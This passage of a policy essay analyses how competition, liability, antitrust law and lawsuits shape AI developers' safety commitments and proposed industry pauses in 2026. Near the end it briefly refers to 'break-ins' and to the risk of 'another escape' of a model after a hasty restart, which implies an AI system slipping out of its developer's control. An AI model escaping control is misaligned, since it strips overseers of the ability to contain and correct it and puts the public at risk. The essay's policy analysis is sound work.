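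Investors don't always reward care. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, reports that AI-related shares fell around the world in September after several AI leaders called for slower progress. Some investors may have sold because the warnings frightened them. But if others sold because they expected slower progress to reduce profits, then the fear of losing investors also pushes developers to hurry, although the sceptics count it as a reason for caution.

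#### Rivals as a reason to loosen safety promises

Companies have been fairly open about how rivals affect their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and it does not appear to have used the exception publicly.

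Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it gave up a promise to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that commitments made by one company alone no longer made sense if competitors were pressing ahead. This is the clearest example of a developer naming its rivals as the reason for loosening a safety commitment. Gan's model predicts this outcome for a voluntary promise.

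Anthropic could reply, perhaps correctly, that a careful company that falls behind loses its influence over how the technology develops, but every developer can say the same about itself. Liability could not easily have made Anthropic keep its promise, because the company would have had to expect training without guaranteed safeguards to cost it more in damages than waiting would cost it in lost profits.

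#### The September agreement and the antitrust suit

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. By early September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rivals at a company meeting. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed that day.

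Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the leaders' exchange was an illegal agreement between competitors that would leave customers with worse products for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules.

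A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Slowing down together is far more effective in Gan's model, but the antitrust suit, whatever its merits, makes that legally riskier. Amodei had anticipated this problem and wrote that it would help for the government to mediate the talks or "at least enable" them. Friedman's proposed antitrust exemption would enable them, and a law setting a common pace would avoid the problem entirely.

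The plaintiffs have a point, because competitors that agree to slow down might also use the agreement to keep prices high or shut out newcomers, and customers can't easily tell a safety agreement from collusion. An agreement limited to published safety conditions and checked by an outside body would be easier to defend than a general understanding among chief executives to slow down.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

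Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward that can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score. A measure that developers can manipulate wouldn't give rivals the quick, reliable view of each other that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need, so the dispute over perplexity is about whether an agreement could work.

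These public exchanges could be a real attempt to escape the race, or an easy way to look responsible. Publishing figures is better evidence of good faith than calling for restraint, because rivals can check the figures. Delaying a finished model because a rival had agreed to do the same would be stronger evidence still, but none of the developers had announced such a delay by early December.

### What lobbying reveals

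Some developers have fought legal liability, which suggests they expect it to affect them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm and, in some cases, before the harm happened. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove most of the enforcement before harm and instead hold companies responsible afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

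In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill to protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. The protection would apply if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

OpenAI evidently thinks that liability for large accidents would cost it something, but the lobbying doesn't show that the cost is large. If the hypothetical cyberattack had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, protection from the $6 billion that liability adds would be worth $6 million a year. That would pay for a good deal of lobbying, but it is tiny compared with the $20 billion that a month's lead is worth. A company can therefore have good reason to fight a liability law even if the law would never change its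 release dates.

Legal uncertainty probably matters too. Investors and insurers dislike a small chance of an enormous judgment even when its expected cost is low, and a company preparing to go public has a particular reason to remove that risk.

OpenAI has moved the other way on binding rules. In September 2026 it emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". LaCasse quotes Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, who wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A company that opposes liability but asks for mandatory rules may simply want cheap rules to replace expensive lawsuits. Competition is a more respectable reason, since a rule that binds everyone hurts a cautious company far less than waiting alone would.

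The bill text a developer accepts is the test of its support for safety rules. A company that supports such rules only if they replace state injury law is asking for a weaker deterrent against accidents whose damages it could afford to pay, in exchange for rules whose strength nobody yet knows.

### Asking a court to stop development

Some plaintiffs are asking courts to restrict AI developers before an accident happens or Congress acts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and on 28 September it asked the judge for a temporary order. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT.

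On 12 November a group of non-profits, including Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative, went further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division, Meta and Google in San Francisco. They want a court order against any further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, the rule against activities that damage the health or comfort of a whole community. As evidence, they cite the break-ins and warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei and Musk, that AI could destroy civilisation.

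Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported in September that lawyers doubted such cases would work. Courts mostly decide disputes between someone who has been hurt and whoever hurt them. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under California's unfair competition law. They generally can't sue over a public nuisance unless their injury is different in kind from everyone else's, and extinction would injure everyone in the same way.

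Plaintiffs who get past these obstacles still have to convince a judge that serious harm is likely enough to justify an order. The railway that stopped someone from removing the pillars under its tracks could show exactly how its trains would fall, but nobody can show how a model that doesn't exist yet would cause a catastrophe. Amodei's estimate of the risk would justify stopping almost any other business, but it is one person's opinion about the whole technology, and it is little evidence of what would happen if these five companies stopped and others carried on. Judges also tend to think that elected lawmakers should make a decision this large.

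If the plaintiffs won anyway, the order, unlike damages, would bind all five companies at once, so none could gain on the others by hurrying. Florida's motion would restrain only OpenAI, whose rivals could use the time to get ahead. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a similar objection, saying that policy should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". Even an order against all five wouldn't reach developers in China.

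The motion may affect OpenAI even if it fails. OpenAI announced its second training pause shortly before Florida filed, so the motion can't have caused it, although the June lawsuit might have played some part. After the filing, Pusateri pointed to the pause and said training would not resume until OpenAI had more safeguards in place. Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending. Until a judge decides, OpenAI has a reason to keep that promise, because another escape after a hasty restart would give Florida its best argument for an order.
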